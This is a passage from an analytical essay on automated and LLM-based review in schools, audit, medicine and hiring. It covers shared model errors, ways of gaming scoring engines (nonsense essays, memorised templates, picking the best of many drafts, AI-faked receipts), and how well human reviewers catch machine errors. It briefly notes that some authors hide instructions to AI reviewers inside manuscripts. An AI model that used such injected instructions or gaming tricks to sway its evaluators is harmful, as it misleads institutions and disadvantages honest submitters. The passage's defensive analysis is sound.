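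Ansari and colleagues' rankings also don't show which models were right, because doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers. A model that has learned that a drug works best will recommend it and rank answers that recommend it above the alternatives. Even if the other seven models disagree, they could all be wrong.

For an institution, the result of Roytburg and colleagues is only partly reassuring. A checker that approves a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem does as much damage as one that favours its own style. Using another company's model may remove the preference for its own style, but it doesn't help if the other model can't solve the problem either. This preference may also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLMs favoured the output of models from the same family.

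Schools also need to know whether LLMs prefer AI writing in general, since that would disadvantage students who write their own essays. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and others, which found that LLMs can favour AI-written medical answers over those written by people. The preference seemed to depend more on length and language than on the models' ability to tell who had written an answer. In one experiment, long answers still got high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A student who writes briefly and plainly could therefore get a lower mark than a classmate who used an LLM, even if the marking LLM can't tell which essay was AI-written.

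### One error repeated in many places

A second opinion from another institution protects people only if the two institutions make different mistakes. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects a suitable applicant 10% of the time. The chance that all five reject her is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all use the same model in the same way.

Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate hiring in which up to 20 firms advertise the same job and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms ranking applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants get no interview. If each firm instead picks an LLM at random from those in the study, about 20% get none. If all the firms used the same LLM, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and 75% would get none.

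These percentages don't measure unfairness by themselves. Twenty firms that all judged applicants perfectly would also agree on the best quarter and leave out the other 75%. Shared errors harm suitable applicants whom the models undervalue, because applying elsewhere no longer helps them. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, in which applicants can do better on average when firms use the same model. Firms still fill about the same number of jobs, and the applicants they all want get more offers to choose from.

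The same risk arises wherever one vendor serves many institutions. Several Medicare Advantage insurers used naviHealth to decide on care after a hospital stay, so a patient who changed insurer might still have had naviHealth review their care. Cambium scores essays for both Texas and New Jersey, but it trains its engines on each state's own human scores, so the engines' errors should overlap less. But a vendor can also correct a known error in a shared system for all its clients at once.

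### Engines trained on human essays

Scoring engines can also misjudge AI-assisted work, but for a different reason. Hao explains that e-rater overrates AI-written essays because it was trained on human ones, in which good language usually accompanies good reasoning. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.7 among human writers, and an engine can measure only language. Its best estimate of how far a writer's reasoning is from average, in standard deviations, is then 0.7 times the figure for language. If an AI-assisted essay has language 2 standard deviations above average but only average reasoning, the engine will estimate its reasoning at 1.4 standard deviations above average.

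The engine has not changed, and the problem can arise without anyone trying to fool it. The engine would still pass an accuracy test on older essays, because the relationship it learned still holds for them. Only a new sample of essays scored by people would reveal the problem.

ETS found the problem in a study of essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The AI-written essays consistently scored higher than the human-written ones on language features, even when their arguments were fairly limited. Hao doesn't give the size of the gap between the scores from e-rater, ETS's automated scoring engine, and those from human raters. The study used essays written entirely by AI, so the effect may be smaller when students use AI only to correct their grammar.

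Hao expects the problem mainly in unsupervised writing, since a test centre can keep AI tools out. He recommends screening for AI-written essays where the rules forbid them, and giving more weight to evidence and reasoning. Screening doesn't help a teacher who allows students to use AI, and reasoning is harder for an engine to measure than grammar. A school could train a new engine on human scores for AI-assisted essays, but would have to retrain it as the tools change. If nearly all students submit polished prose, language features will be much less useful for telling them apart, however well the engine is trained.

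### When a second check adds evidence

Human checkers share errors too. Markers learn from the same guide, and auditors at one firm follow the same methods. Replacing an LLM with a second person therefore doesn't guarantee independence, but the available evidence suggests that people's errors overlap less. Kohli estimates that, on the same kinds of questions, ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, while nine LLMs count as 2.2 to 2.5 independent LLMs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older LLMs on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

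Kohli's comparison favors people, however, because it defined the right answer as whatever most people chose. A mistake that most people made counted as correct, and an LLM that avoided it was marked wrong. An institution that cares about the truth, rather than agreement with human opinion, would need questions whose answers can be established some other way.

Checking can also be easier than producing. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are right. A model may therefore catch errors that it would have made itself. Roytburg and colleagues' data offer some evidence of this. When 11 models compared their own wrong answers to mathematics problems with correct ones, they gave their own answers an average probability of about 39%, so they did better than chance at recognising solutions they had failed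 to find. This task was easier than checking a wrong answer alone, because the models could also see a correct one.

This advantage is also smaller for some kinds of work. To check whether a paper's idea is new, a reviewer has to search the literature much as the author should have. An auditor looking for bills missing from the accounts gets little help from the recorded entries.

The most reliable way to add independent evidence is to use something other than another model's opinion. A program can recalculate a total, a library catalogue can show whether a cited book exists, and a bank can confirm a balance. The AAAI conference's review system ran code for this reason. If 3% of items contained an error that one LLM had approved, and a second LLM approved 80% of those errors, 2.4% of items would still contain an error. A comparison with bank records that caught 80% of the original errors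 would instead leave 0.6%.

Calculations and records provide a check independent of the model only if the model doesn't control what goes into them. If an LLM misreads a £10,000 invoice as £1,000, the total will be wrong even if a calculator does the sum. Having a separate program take the amounts directly from the supplier's records is safer. Some errors, such as a weak argument in an essay, can't be checked against a record.

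An institution can also measure how much its own models' errors overlap. It needs a random sample of work whose right answers it has established without relying on either model. It then counts how many of the producer's errors the checker approves. With a 10% error rate, 1,000 items contain about 100 errors, and if the checker approves 50 of them, the true share is probably between 40% and 60%. A sample of 100 items would contain only about 10 errors, too few for a useful estimate. The institution would also have to repeat the test whenever either model changes, and it often won't know which model its students or clients are using.

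## Gaming an automated reviewer

Gaming an automated reviewer means changing a submission to get a better verdict without improving the qualities the review is meant to measure. A submitter can deliberately look for the reviewer's weaknesses to do this. Automated reviewers are vulnerable to gaming because they apply the same rules to everyone, seldom change, and cost little to consult.

### How a score stops tracking quality

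A scoring engine may give credit for long words because good writers used more of them in the essays it learned from. Once students find this out, weak writers start using long words too, and word length no longer separates them from good writers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In his original 1975 version, which was about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control.

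Students rarely get to study a human marker's weaknesses, because the next essay usually goes to a different marker and the result may take weeks. With a machine, a student can submit a draft, change one thing and submit it again. Les Perelman's *BABEL Generator* mentions ScoreItNow, a website where people preparing for the GRE admissions test could write practice essays and have them scored. A trick that one person discovers this way also works for everyone who hears about it.

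Adapting to an automated reviewer can be honest. If students start proofreading because they learn that a grading engine penalises spelling mistakes, both their scores and their essays improve. A useful test is whether a careful reader who never saw the score would also prefer the new version. Padding an essay with long words fails this test because it doesn't make the essay better. A forged invoice might pass, however, because a reader who doesn't detect the forgery would prefer it to no invoice.

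The test also fails when the institution cares more about the writer than the text. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that essays by an LLM told to do well on each part of the marking guide can get grades as high as students' or higher. The grades may be right for the text without showing whether a student can write.

### The best of ten drafts

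A submitter can gain from an automated checker without knowing anything about how it works. Suppose a student has ten drafts of equal quality, runs them all through the checker, and submits the one with the highest score. Each score is:

score = quality + draft-specific noise

The noise is the part of the checker's error that varies from draft to draft, for instance because one of them happens to use phrases the checker overvalues. Since quality is the same throughout, the student is choosing purely on noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and is independent across drafts, the expected gain depends only on the number of drafts:

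| Drafts scored | Expected gain, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

An LLM can write ten drafts in minutes. If all ten deserve 66 and the grader's marks have a standard deviation of 4, the top score would be about 72, enough to turn an Upper Second into a First.

The gain is smaller if the drafts are light rewordings, because the checker will make similar errors on all of them. Part of the gain is deserved if the drafts differ in quality. If real quality also varied by 4 marks, the winning draft would score about 8.7 marks above the average, and half of that would come from its higher quality.

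The trick also works only if the official checker makes the same errors as the one the student practised on. If both are the same engine, and it always gives the same text the same score, the errors will repeat exactly. If the school uses a different model, and its draft-specific errors have the same spread as those of the student's model and a correlation of 0.6 with them, the student keeps 60% of the gain. Models tend to share errors, so keeping the choice of model secret is weaker protection than it seems. A human marker's errors probably overlap less with the model's, so most of the gain should disappear.

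### Nonsense essays

In 2014 Perelman, the critic of the Shermis and Hamner study, used a program called the BABEL Generator to show how little some scoring engines understood. The program turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Given "snow" and "holidays", it wrote that "snowfall is pugnaciously Libertarian". One of its essays scored 5.4 out of 6 on MY Access!, a writing tutor that shared its scoring technology with a business school admissions test, according to Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper*.

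ETS tested e-rater in the same way on a larger scale. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that researchers generated 106,239 nonsense essays for 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, on scales of up to 6 points. A 2016 version, which added measures of coherence and grammar, gave many of them a 3 on three of the five tasks, but scores on the other two hardly changed. E-rater calculated a weighted sum of features such as grammar, vocabulary and sentence variety, and the nonsense essays did well on enough of these to score highly.

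The researchers then trained a detector on e-rater's own features, and it separated nonsense from real essays perfectly in a test on about 41,000 essays. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged only 90, and all but one of those had a human score of 1 or lower. (The paper's abstract says 76, which is the count for one of the five tasks.)

Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, replied that ETS had solved a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run the generator during an exam. He had built it to show that scoring engines reward the wrong things, and a detector for its output doesn't change what they reward. Cahill and colleagues accept that students are unlikely to write such text and that a mixture of sense and nonsense would be harder to detect. But they cite a 2014 experiment on a milder trick that students could use. Researchers replaced up to 5% of the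 words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. The GRE also used human raters and sent an essay to a second one when e-rater and the first strongly disagreed, so pure nonsense would have been unlikely to earn a high final score.

Some newer systems resist the old tricks. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system in which LLMs look for relevant behaviour in short answers about workplace and social situations, and a statistical model turns their findings into a score from 1 to 5. They altered 545 student answers and scored them again:

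| Change to the answer | Average score (originally 3.11) |
|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| State which skill the question tests | 3.09 |
| Retell the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |

Walsh and Ivan note that in an earlier study of a language-model-based engine, repeating the answer had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The stock sentence raised scores only slightly on average, but it narrowed their spread, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones.

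The test has limits. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, and the exam has low stakes. They also tried only a fixed list of tricks, whereas students with something to gain would keep looking for new ones. Other LLM markers may be easier to game, since those in the OpRaise study gave higher marks to longer essays with a wider vocabulary.

### Memorised templates

Real candidates can memorise a template, a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. The Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take to qualify for university places, jobs and residency, draws on too many questions for candidates to memorise an answer to each, but a template fits nearly all of them. One that circulates online begins with a "colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap. Its promoters hope the scoring engine will reward its varied sentences, advanced vocabulary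 and linking phrases.

Since 2022 Pearson has used a second machine-learning system to detect memorised text and heavily templated answers. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, explain that the system scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of gaming, based on its resemblance to known templates and the amount of original content. Answers above a threshold get a mark of zero. Some stock phrases are acceptable, because an essay with no "in conclusion" or "on the contrary" would be hard to follow.

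*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the essay detector on 106 answers. The detector caught 32 of the 55 answers that people had labelled as heavily templated, or 58%, and flagged none of the other 51. This is encouraging, but no false alarms in 51 answers is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The labels are also uncertain. When two people separately judged whether each of 4,000 answers used a template, they agreed on only 77%.

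After Pearson released the first detector, the share of answers it flagged steadily fell. Candidates were still using templates, but influencers were telling them that the "algorithm had changed" and recommending new ones. Each time Pearson updated its list of templates and released a new model, detections jumped and then fell again.

Some of the coaching did improve, and came closer to teaching candidates to write an essay. Online videos increasingly told them that a template alone would not earn a high score, and that they should address the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and check their grammar.

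### Fake receipts, invoices and papers

Faking a receipt used to take photo-editing skills or a template from a disreputable website. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AI had become the most common way to fake an expense receipt. *AI-Generated Receipts Reshape Expense Fraud Controls*, from Business 2 Community, cites figures from AppZen, a company that sells expense-checking software. AI-made receipts rose from none of the fakes AppZen flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% of them. Over that period, it found 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total.

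The 70.8% is a share of the fakes that AppZen caught, not of all receipts. It excludes fakes the software missed, and part of the rise could come from better detection of AI images. Half of the AI fakes were for $32 or less, and the average was about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from older templates. Small claims are more likely to fall below a company's limit for automatic payment.

In a survey for Emburse, another expense software company, 40% of American workers and 29% of British workers admitted using AI to make a fake receipt. Business 2 Community also reports that 19% invented a purchase, 15% inflated a real one and 6% recreated a lost receipt. These three figures add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of all the American respondents. The workers who recreated lost receipts were claiming money they were owed, but with a false document.

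Employees send these receipts to their employers, so the figures don't show how much forged evidence reaches outside auditors. A forged bank statement can make a company's accounts materially wrong, which a $32 receipt won't. In Accounting Today's *34% of internal auditors unsure if they were targets of AI-enabled fraud*, 65% of the internal auditors polled named fabricated invoices or financial documents as a main risk, a measure of concern rather than incidents. In City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, Rakesh Shaunak, who runs the audit firm MHA, said his firm had not seen a widespread rise in clients deliberately supplying false data, but had seen finance teams use AI to draft explanations and technical papers. These may be honest, but a well-written explanation is no longer much of a sign that the client has thought the issue through.

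In tests in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), mid-2025 AI reviewers accepted fabricated scientific papers at rates of up to 82%. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, the same trick ICML used to catch reviewers who broke its rules.

### Defences and their limits

The best defence against a forged document is to get the information from an independent source. An auditor who asks the bank for a balance doesn't need to decide whether the client's PDF is real. SMS Magazine reports that Australia's auditing standards board suggests auditors may need to rely more on such direct confirmations. Podnikatel.cz's *AI umí vytvořit falešnou fakturu s originálním logem* passes on security companies' advice to match each invoice with an order and proof of delivery, and to call a known contact before changing a supplier's bank details. It warns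 that ordinary PDF checks may classify a forged invoice as trustworthy because they look for malicious code.

Confirmation fails if the submitter controls the channel. A dishonest manager who supplies the supplier's email address can answer the auditor's question himself, and an employee who can create orders and delivery records can forge all three documents. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW told City AM that auditors may need to be present when a client generates key evidence. That might mean watching the client download a bank statement, which takes time. Accounting Today's *Auditing in the age of AI fakes* argues that an audit would become unworkable if auditors had to validate every file in depth. It recommends focusing on the documents where a forgery would matter most, such as bank statements, shipping records and confirmations that pass through management.

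Often no outside party can confirm a scientific paper's results, but a conference can require the data and code. A reviewer, human or machine, can then rerun the analysis and check whether it produces the published result. This would catch someone who invented only a table of results, but it might miss someone who invented the data. Inventing thousands of measurements that look natural does take more work than inventing a table of ten numbers. Researchers often can't share patient records or commercial data, and some experiments cost too much to repeat.

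Random human checks help because nobody can predict which cases they will cover, and a trick tuned to the machine may not work on a person. But Samant and colleagues found that a human rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises the template only after reading nearly the same words several times. Software that compares thousands of answers is better placed to notice the repetition, so it works well to have software search for suspicious similarities and people judge individual answers.

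An institution can also change its tasks or criteria before tricks become established. Pearson (2025) announced two new speaking tasks for the PTE from that August, along with human experts to help the AI detect copied answers. Each change makes some memorised material useless, but coaches will start work on the new tasks straight away. Changes also disrupt honest candidates who prepared for the old test and make scores harder to compare from year to year.

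### How much inspection is enough

Penalties can make up for imperfect detection. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, gaming doesn't pay if:

inspection rate × detection rate × total loss if caught > gain

The detection rate is the chance that an inspection exposes the gaming. The total loss includes the forfeited gain and any penalty. With a gain of 10, a total loss of 100 and a detection rate of 50%, the institution must inspect at least 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 20% of submissions, the rate at which cheating breaks even.

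| Detection rate | Inspection needed, loss of 50 | Inspection needed, loss of 100 | Inspection needed, loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | impossible | 100% | 50% |

If an employer does nothing more than refuse to pay a fake receipt, the total loss equals the gain. The condition then can't hold, since neither rate can exceed 100%, so the employee may as well try.

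Automated review makes it easy to inspect everything, but that doesn't guarantee it will deter people from gaming it. Suppose a candidate's honest essay would score 2, while a template essay would score 4 if undetected and 0 if detected. If the detector inspects every essay and catches 58% of templates, a template's expected score is 0.42 × 4 = 1.7, so this candidate does better writing honestly. A candidate whose honest essay would score 1 still does better with the template. The threat of a zero therefore deters the weakest candidates least, because they have the least to lose. If new templates cut the detection rate to 40%, the expected score rises to 2.4, and the first candidate would use one too.

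The detection rate can also differ from person to person. For someone who has already run a forgery through the same software and seen it pass, the rate is close to zero however much the institution inspects. Random human checks restore some of the risk of being caught.

According to the formula, an institution could deter cheating by inspecting very few submissions and punishing the guilty severely. But checkers sometimes accuse honest people. If a tax office inspects 20% of 10,000 honest returns and wrongly accuses 1% of those it inspects, 20 innocent people are punished. Doubling the penalty and halving the inspections would, in theory, deter cheats just as well and halve the number of wrongly accused, but each would receive twice the penalty. The formula also assumes that people know the odds of being caught. A student who has never heard of anyone getting caught may ignore even a severe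 penalty.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Secrecy makes it harder to find out which features a checker rewards. It works best for a short time or against people who get only one attempt. When thousands of candidates compare scores online, as PTE candidates do, the rules gradually leak. The people who learn them first are often those who can pay a coach.

Secrecy about how an automated reviewer works also leaves honest people guessing. Hughes and Clesham report that coaches have told PTE candidates to speak robotically or unnaturally fast, put on a British accent, repeat only part of a sentence, or fill every silence with irrelevant words. Without meaning to cheat, these candidates followed bad advice about how the engine works and practised it instead of English. Secrecy may not keep people honest either. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's card experiment, secret rules seemed to encourage people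 to tell the machine bigger lies.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the standard for good work and keep the details of enforcement secret, such as which submissions a person will read and what score triggers an investigation. Students can then work toward the standard without knowing when a trick will go unnoticed. Publishing a criterion does little harm if it closely matches what the institution wants. A company that knows its auditor will ask the bank for the balance can't do much with that knowledge except report the right number. If a rule such as "reward long words" would become useless once everyone knew it, the institution needs a better rule.

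People accused of gaming need more information than the public does. Hughes and Clesham report that every template on Pearson's list for the essay task comes from a test preparation website or forum. Pearson could therefore keep its threshold secret and still show candidates who got a zero which passages matched, so that they could dispute the match.

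## How well people check the machine's verdict

Nearly every institution that uses automated review says a person makes the final decision. A clinician must review every refusal in Medicare's WISeR pilot, and a partner signs every audit opinion. But when researchers plant errors in a machine's advice, people often miss many of them. An institution therefore can't rely much on a reviewer's approval unless it knows how many errors its reviewers catch.

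### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to reach her own verdict. If she must sign off 200 verdicts in an eight-hour day, she has 2.4 minutes for each. Checking can take longer than doing the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. It concludes that doctors may spend more time editing an AI's draft reply than writing one themselves.

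The person checking also needs the evidence behind the verdict. An auditor who sees only an LLM's summary of a contract can check whether the conclusion follows from the summary, but not whether the summary left out a clause. The person checking needs to know the work well enough to have done it without the machine, too.

None of this helps if the reviewer can't overrule the machine or is penalized for doing so. A target like the one reported at naviHealth, to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, discourages staff from disagreeing with the prediction even if they are free to. Small obstacles matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

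### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without questioning it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. India's audit regulator warned auditors about automation bias in August 2026. According to Financial Express, the regulator's view is that software can't exercise scepticism on an auditor's behalf.

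Most of the experiments with LLMs come from medicine. In a simulation described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to address the error adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), so only roughly 25% to 35% caught it. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

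Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors inserted. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the average difference probably understates the effect on those who did.

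Warnings about an AI's reliability may help people check its advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72 physicians assess six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Errors had been planted in the advice on three of the cases. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. But the ratings came from three other LLMs, which may spot planted errors more easily than the errors LLMs tend to make themselves, so the warnings could work less well in practice.

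Experience also helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
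|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A real tool would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but people may watch less closely for errors they seldom see.

### When people resist bad advice

Some studies find much less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that resembled their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in the studies that found it among experts doing realistic work.

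In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then judged again with advice from an AI. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The study therefore puts automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so when bad advice could have misled the experts, they followed it more than 7% of the time. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

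Some evidence from a real clinic is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assessment. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious error in the assessment.

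These results may differ partly because people can catch a mistake more easily when they know the task, care about the answer and can check it quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, an auditor can check a conclusion more easily when the AI cites the page of the clause behind it, but a fluent paragraph defending the conclusion may only make it more persuasive.

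### Who judges first

Institutions can ask a reviewer to judge a case before seeing the machine's verdict, show her the verdict first, or send her only the cases that software has flagged. Earlier research found that the first approach, known as cognitive forcing, reduces over-reliance on the machine.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American doctors diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other answered first, using only conventional resources, then saw the AI's diagnoses and could revise their answers.

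| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who judged first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Overall, there was no statistically significant difference between doctors who saw the AI's advice first and those who judged the case first. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better. This is unsurprising because the AI was better than the unaided doctors at these cases, so relying on it usually helped. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in its advice. With a worse AI, judging first might have produced better results.

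Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's verdict. Everett and colleagues could therefore see that, for diagnosis and next steps, the AI's advice raised scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. An institution that shows its reviewers the machine's verdict first can't separate their judgement from the machine's in this way.

The human verdict can also influence the machine's. The doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and it tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. An institution can avoid this by having the machine finish its verdict before it receives the human one.

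Doctors who judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict took 688 seconds per case on average, and those who saw the verdict first took 631. This difference could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant among doctors who followed the instructions. Showing the verdict first saves much more time than this only if reviewers stop examining the whole case, which is also when they are most likely to miss something.

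Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine makes 30 errors in 1,000 files. A person who judges files without seeing the machine's verdict takes 20 minutes per file and catches 70% of the machine's errors, while a person who starts from the verdict takes 5 minutes per file and catches 40%. Software can also flag 100 files, which contain 18 of the errors, for people to judge without seeing the verdict. The example leaves out people's own mistakes and the time needed to settle disagreements.

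| Arrangement | Human time | Machine errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Person judges every file first | 333 hours | 9 |
| Person sees the machine's verdict on every file first | 83 hours | 18 |
| Person judges only flagged files | 33 hours | about 17 |

Flagging works well in this example because the flags are good. Even so, 12 of the 17 remaining errors are in files that nobody opened. If the flagged files contained only a quarter of the errors, about 25 errors would remain.

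*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes setting the threshold for human review according to the error rate an institution will accept. Experts first evaluate some of the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The institution then releases as many answers as it can without exceeding that rate and sends the rest to people. Any method requires a minimum amount of expert checking. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of released answers are wrong, experts would have to check a random sample of about 150 and find no errors.

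A flag can also bias the person who receives it. An official who knows that software has marked a file as suspicious may keep looking until she finds a fault, as Dutch officials may have done with childcare benefits. If she also received some unflagged files, without being told which were which, she would have less reason to assume that a given file was faulty. Her results would also show how often she finds fault with ordinary files.

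### Arriving at the last stage

When AI agents do the work, the reviewer may see only the end of it. In November 2026 the accountancy firm Grant Thornton warned about this in the Financial Times, according to the Greek business site ot.gr. David Gartside, the firm's head of digital technology, compared the danger to the complacency of drivers in partly self-driving cars. He argued that an auditor shouldn't take over only for the last stage of a job that an agent has done almost entirely, because she may be unable to detect a fundamental mistake made at the start.

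Gartside's argument is sound, although Grant Thornton has a commercial reason to stress human judgement because it competes with the Big Four, which can spend more on AI. In the earlier sales-contract example, an LLM overlooked a refund right and the system left 300 contracts out of the audit sample. A partner who reads the final memo will see only the contracts that the team tested, and may find nothing wrong with them. To find the mistake, she would have to check the contracts that the system excluded.

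The FRC's advice to check results early in the chain applies to human reviewers too. But the FRC also warns that automation bias can affect people's decisions at these checkpoints, such as whether to let an agent continue. So more checkpoints help only if the reviewer looks at the evidence at each one. Grant Thornton is testing cognitive forcing, in which auditors form a view before they see the AI's assessment, but ot.gr gives no results.

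### When two heads are better than one

A person and a machine together can outperform either alone if they are good at different things and the institution knows which to trust for each kind of item. Suppose half the items in a review are calculations and half are judgements. The machine gets 98% of the calculations and 70% of the judgements right, and the person gets 90% and 85%. Overall, the machine is right 84% of the time and the person 87.5%. If the machine handles the calculations and the person the judgements, together they are right 91.5% of the time.

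Everett and colleagues cite research by Wilder and colleagues, who took a similar approach to detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes. They trained a model to be most useful where pathologists were weakest and to learn when to defer to them.

Simply giving people a good tool often achieves less. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without one, although the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. People can therefore underuse good advice as well as rely too much on bad advice. Everett and colleagues found larger gains using the same cases. They credit the design of their system, since the AI alone scored about as well in both studies, but their doctors also had more experience with such tools. Even in their trial, doctors with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

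*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) helps explain why combining human and AI verdicts is hard. It considers fixed rules that combine the two parties' stated probabilities into a single yes or no. It assumes the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the cases rated at 70% really are a yes. The theorem shows that unless a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will be less accurate than both in some situations.

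People and machines can still work together usefully. The theorem rules out a way of combining their judgments that is safe everywhere without knowing anything about either one. An institution that has measured where its staff and its machine go wrong needs only a rule that works for its own cases.

### How a human check can protect a bad system

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human check can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for certain decisions only if those decisions get "meaningful human review".

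Rules that require human oversight let agencies use controversial algorithms. Green's review suggests that people can't reliably provide this oversight. The algorithm's mistakes then continue, while the policy creates a false sense of security and makes the algorithm easier to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

Green wrote before LLMs came into wide use, and newer experiments suggest he was somewhat too pessimistic about reviewers. Experts do catch some errors, and better-designed advice seems to help them catch more. But a rule that only requires a person to be involved doesn't require that the person be an expert or that the advice be better designed.

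Checking cases one at a time also won't reveal some flaws. An official who checked every Robodebt calculation would have found the arithmetic correct, because the flaw was the use of averaging.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing any use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. He also thinks an agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, even with oversight. These requirements would slow down useful tools as well as harmful ones, and public approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood the evidence. Still, it is reasonable to ask for proof that the reviewers catch errors, and an institution can get that proof fairly cheaply.

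### Measuring a sign-off

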